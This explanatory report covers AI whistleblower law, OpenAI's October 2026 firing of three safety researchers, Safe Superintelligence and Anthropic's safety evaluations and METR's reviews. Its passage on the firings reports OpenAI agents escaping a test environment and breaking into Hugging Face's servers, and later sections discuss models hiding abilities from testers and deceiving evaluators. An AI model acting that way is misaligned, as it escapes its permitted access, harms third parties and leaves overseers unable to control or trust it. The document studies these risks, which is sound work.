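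On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman to ask how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone had suffered for making one. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. The answer matters because a handbook that permits reports to the government gives employees little protection if a signed agreement forbids those reports. Warren and Trahan wrote that OpenAI's staff seemed to have raised concerns only after a product was released, when a warning can do less good.

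William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) says that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing and might miss dangerous abilities in future models. It also says that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Aschenbrenner says he gave OpenAI's board a memo about weak security before the company dismissed him.

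Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it. He also wanted mandatory third-party testing before and after release, which would make the public less dependent on whistleblowers.

### California's SB 53

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Most of the law deals with transparency, including requiring large AI companies to publish safety frameworks. Its whistleblower section forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act.

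California's law protects few people. Its ban on contracts that silence staff applies to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An engineer on a product team who sees a rushed test would probably not count. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

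It also sets a high threshold for what they can report. They must believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 comes closest to the letter's second principle. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must also send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to directors. That is more follow-up than the signatories asked for. But the law provides no independent expert body. It also does not address public criticism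 or the public disclosure of confidential information, which the third and fourth principles cover.

The tester in the example would have more protection in California in 2026 than in 2024. Assessing risk is her job, so the law covers her. If the company's published framework promised four weeks of testing, cutting that to one could break the law, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. She could then report the violation without having to prove a catastrophic danger. If the framework was vague about how long tests take, she would still have to argue that the danger was catastrophic.

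### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had written to OpenAI in August 2024 about its agreements, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with five senators from both parties on 15 May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the United States. They could report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, even if they turned out to be wrong.

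| | Right to Warn letter | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary request | In force since January 2026 | Proposed |
| Who can report | Current and former employees | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Any risk-related concern | Catastrophic risks only | Substantial and specific dangers |
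| Outside recipients | Regulators, an independent organisation, the public | Attorney General, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Confidential information made public | After other channels fail, or if no adequate one exists | Not protected | Not protected |

The federal standard is much broader than California's. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not taken "substantial and specific" to require a catastrophe. The standard still may not cover the tester, because her complaint is that the test was too short to show whether the model is dangerous. A lawyer could argue that skipping a proper test is a failure to respond to a known danger, but the company would answer that she had not identified a specific danger.

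An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, after 180 days without a final decision, go to court. The remedies would include getting the job back and twice the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The bill takes its burden of proof from a law that protects airline workers. Employees would have to show that their report contributed to the retaliation. The employer would then lose unless it proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

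AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to protect public disclosure too, when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This proposal is close to the letter's fourth principle, but in urgent cases it requires the danger to be serious, which the letter did not. Someone would still have to judge whether other channels had failed.

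The bill has made little progress by itself. As of May 2026, BillTrack50 listed no action since the Senate had sent it to a committee on the day of its introduction. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress on 17 November to finish passing the bill, so the protections were not yet law. They will become law this way only if the final text includes them.

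Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte drafted a separate bill to override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, the bill could weaken existing protections by suspending parts of SB 53.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which investigated and published a detailed report in late August.

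OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

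These accounts overlap more than they seem to. A company could object to how Korbak spoke to METR because he passed on something sensitive, or it could use that as an excuse to get rid of a critic. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what he told METR and what the policy allowed. OpenAI could settle much of this by describing the information in general terms, and its failure to do so makes its account harder to believe. But Achiam's warning applies here too, since a company that gives evaluators access has to trust its staff to respect the limits on what they share.

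Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly have protected the three. Both list who employees can safely report to, and neither list includes outside evaluators such as METR. In 2024, the Right to Warn signatories had asked for this kind of recipient, an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If a law covered such conversations and used the federal bill's burden of proof, Korbak would need to show that talking to METR about a danger had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

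## Safe Superintelligence and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 19 June 2024, two weeks after the Right to Warn letter, Ilya Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Sutskever had left OpenAI in May. He announced SSI with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, whom Hetzner (2024) described as a former AI executive at Apple. The letter's signatories wanted outsiders to know more about what AI companies were building, but SSI has told them almost nothing. The day after the announcement, Anthropic, where Jan Leike now worked, released Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public. Both companies said safety was central to their work. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, while Anthropic was selling each generation of its models.

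### One goal and one product

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence called itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders planned to treat safety and capabilities together as technical problems, and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They said they would avoid the distraction of product cycles, and that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

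Complaints that OpenAI had put products before safety help explain the appeal of releasing nothing. A company that releases nothing has no launch date to rush for, gives its rivals less reason to hurry, and doesn't expose a model to misuse by criminals.

But the strategy has drawbacks. Without revenue, SSI depends entirely on its investors, who may apply commercial pressure of their own. Outside researchers can't test a model that only its makers can use. The company also learns nothing from customers, who try things no test team would think of and could expose faults in weak models before those faults appear in a superintelligence.

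The founders said very little about their method in 2024. Their promise of "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" was vague. A year earlier, Sutskever and Leike had given OpenAI's Superalignment team a deadline, a research plan and a standard for success. SSI published nothing comparable and didn't explain how it would measure safety or capabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether safety is ahead.

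### Two years without a release

In September 2024, when SSI had ten employees, investors put in $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025, the company raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion from investors including Alphabet and Nvidia, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026).

Meta also tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever refused. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence*, Gross left for Meta in July 2025 and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

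Sutskever discussed some of his thinking in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) recounts that he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies improved models mainly by adding data, parameters and computing power. He thought more scaling would still help but would rarely bring another fundamental leap, so the field was returning to research. He also said that current models generalize much worse than people do, which he considered one of their most basic problems. These views explain why a small company might think it could compete with much richer ones, though identifying the problem does not provide a way to solve it.

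In the same interview he acknowledged that even a straight shot to superintelligence could involve gradual deployment. That would let SSI learn some of what its founding plan gave up by not putting its systems into use along the way. It would also make the company more like Anthropic, depending on how early deployment began.

On 27 July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a partnership and a "substantial" investment that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that SSI expected to reach that level within 12 months. The companies didn't disclose the terms. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put NVIDIA's investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion, though the three sums add up to $8 billion.

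Nvidia had seen some of SSI's research before it invested, according to IT之家's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. That is some evidence that the research is promising. But Nvidia also makes the chips SSI will need, and Globes thought Nvidia would probably get its money back through chip sales. Nvidia could therefore profit from the deal even if SSI never solved the safety problem.

In August Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said that the company would soon launch its first model. The model was rumoured to keep learning by updating its weights as it read, whereas today's models lose what they read once a conversation ends. But by 14 November SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). FutureSearch noted that Sutskever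 has left open the possibility of publishing safety research while keeping the rest private.

SSI planned this silence, so it doesn't mean that the company has failed, but it leaves outsiders with no evidence for either the superintelligence or the safety that the founders promised. SSI's plan to escape commercial pressure also looks less secure than it did in 2024. Globes reported in August that some of the company's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

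### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a middle-sized model, on 20 June 2024. It beat Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, on nearly every test and ran twice as fast at a fifth of the price. Anthropic offered it free on its website and phone app, with higher limits for paying customers. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) said he thought it was probably the best language model then available. He also listed Opus's prices, which the table below includes.

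| | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $15 | $3 |
| Price per million tokens written | $75 | $15 |
| GPQA, single answer | 50.4% | 59.4% |
| GPQA, vote over 32 answers | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Internal coding-agent test | 38% | 64% |

The scores come from Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. GPQA is the science test that Aschenbrenner expected models to master soon. In the single-answer method, the model writes out its reasoning and answers once. In the voting method, it gets five worked examples and answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer counts.

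Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% with single answers, 9 percentage points higher than Opus, and its lead was nearly 8 points when both models used voting. The score of about 60% that people often quote for Opus comes from voting, so comparing it with the new model's single-answer score makes it look as if Anthropic had made no progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 53.6% with single answers. GPT-4o was still ahead on a test of mathematical problem solving, by 76.6% to 71.1%.

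The coding test was closer to real work. Anthropic took actual pull requests (proposed code changes) from open-source projects and gave the model a description of each fix or feature. The model could search the code, edit files, run programs and correct its own mistakes, in a sealed environment without internet access. A typical change involved three or four files, and some involved as many as twenty. The model succeeded only if the finished code passed all the project's tests, including tests for the new change, which it could not see.

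The hidden tests made it hard to pass with code that only looked right. However, the projects were public, so some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data, and passing tests doesn't prove that code is secure or easy to maintain. Because the test was internal, other researchers couldn't repeat it. The jump from 38% to 64% is still too large to dismiss, since both models were given the same test.

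As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### How Anthropic decided on ASL-2

Anthropic rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic took this rating to mean that the model posed no risk of catastrophic harm. The version of the policy then in force reserved ASL-3 for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomous abilities.

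Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three kinds of danger. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it tested the model's knowledge and measured how much the model helped non-experts. For cybersecurity, the model tried to find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems. For autonomy, the model wrote code that had to pass fixed tests, much as in the coding evaluation.

Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern" in each area as an early sign that a model was getting close to ASL-3. If the model had crossed one, a council of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of the evaluations and outside experts would have met to decide whether it needed more intensive tests or stronger protection. It would not have moved to ASL-3 automatically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet crossed none of the thresholds, but the addendum gives neither the thresholds nor the model's scores,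 so readers can't see how close it came.

The policy did not require any of these tests. It called for the full set only when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one tested, about 0.6 OOMs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of that. But its success rate on coding tasks had risen by more than two thirds. Anthropic attributed the gains in risk-related areas to incremental training and better ways of drawing out the model's abilities, which resemble what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling. Anthropic was right to test the model anyway, because a trigger based on effective compute can miss such gains.

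Safety training made the results harder to interpret. A model that refuses to discuss weapons will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge even if it knows the answers. Anthropic therefore used internal techniques to get answers without refusals. It conceded that the results might still be too low, because a model trained to be harmless may hedge on dangerous questions.

The UK government's AI Safety Institute also tested a nearly final version of the model before release and shared its results with its American counterpart. This showed that a company could give a government access to an unreleased model and still launch on schedule. Anthropic reported that the institute had finished testing but not what it found, so the public couldn't tell from the tests whether the model was safe. Anthropic also didn't say what would have happened if the institute had objected. METR did a first exploration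 of the model's autonomous abilities, and the addendum omits those findings too.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

### The dispute over pushing the frontier

Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". Some critics objected because they believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capability, and it was now advertising that it had done so.

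The critics relied mostly on private conversations from Anthropic's early years, which left some people believing that the company would build leading models for research but let others release such models first. Anthropic seems not to have made that promise in any public document. Its Responsible Scaling Policy allows more capable models as long as the safeguards keep up. Without a written promise, it is hard to say that Anthropic broke its word, though people who joined or supported the company because of such conversations could reasonably feel misled.

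Anthropic's defence is that safety research needs leading models. Some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people running a test, may appear only in models capable enough to do it well, and a method that controls a weak model may fail on a stronger one. The company still makes a case for its position at the frontier. Its August 2026 report includes a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

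This is a good argument for building leading models, but a weaker one for releasing them. Researchers at Anthropic could have studied Claude 3.5 Sonnet without releasing it, and offering it to the public at a fifth of the old price put pressure on competitors to respond. Sales do help pay for the next model, though, and outside researchers can study a released model. SSI has not put pressure on rivals by launching a model, but it has also published nothing that could help anyone else make AI safer.

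Mowshowitz seemed torn about Anthropic. In October 2026 he praised the company for taking bold stands at substantial cost. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) also wrote that it "produces very good models", but that this was "not entirely a good thing". He thought Anthropic could be the best company available and still fall short of what the situation required.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

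By 2026 Anthropic was making a much longer argument for the safety of its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The previous report, from February, rated it very low.

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It also considers it very unlikely that a model is severely and broadly misaligned without anyone having noticed. If it is wrong about this, it expects its safeguards to be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic's tests would reveal a badly misaligned model.

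METR was not confident that they would. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

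The ASL-2 rating in 2024 had also depended on what the model could not do. That is a sound reason to release a weak model, but it becomes less convincing as models become more capable. Anthropic needs better evidence of alignment before limited capability can no longer justify a release.

The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions. On 15 October, shortly before the review came out, Anthropic announced much broader access for METR. Six METR staff would get roughly the same use of internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*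 (春夏冬, 2026).

METR used broader access for two studies published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research, the process that Aschenbrenner expected to set off an intelligence explosion. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

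The other study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was limited in a different way. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence for those conclusions. METR added that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.
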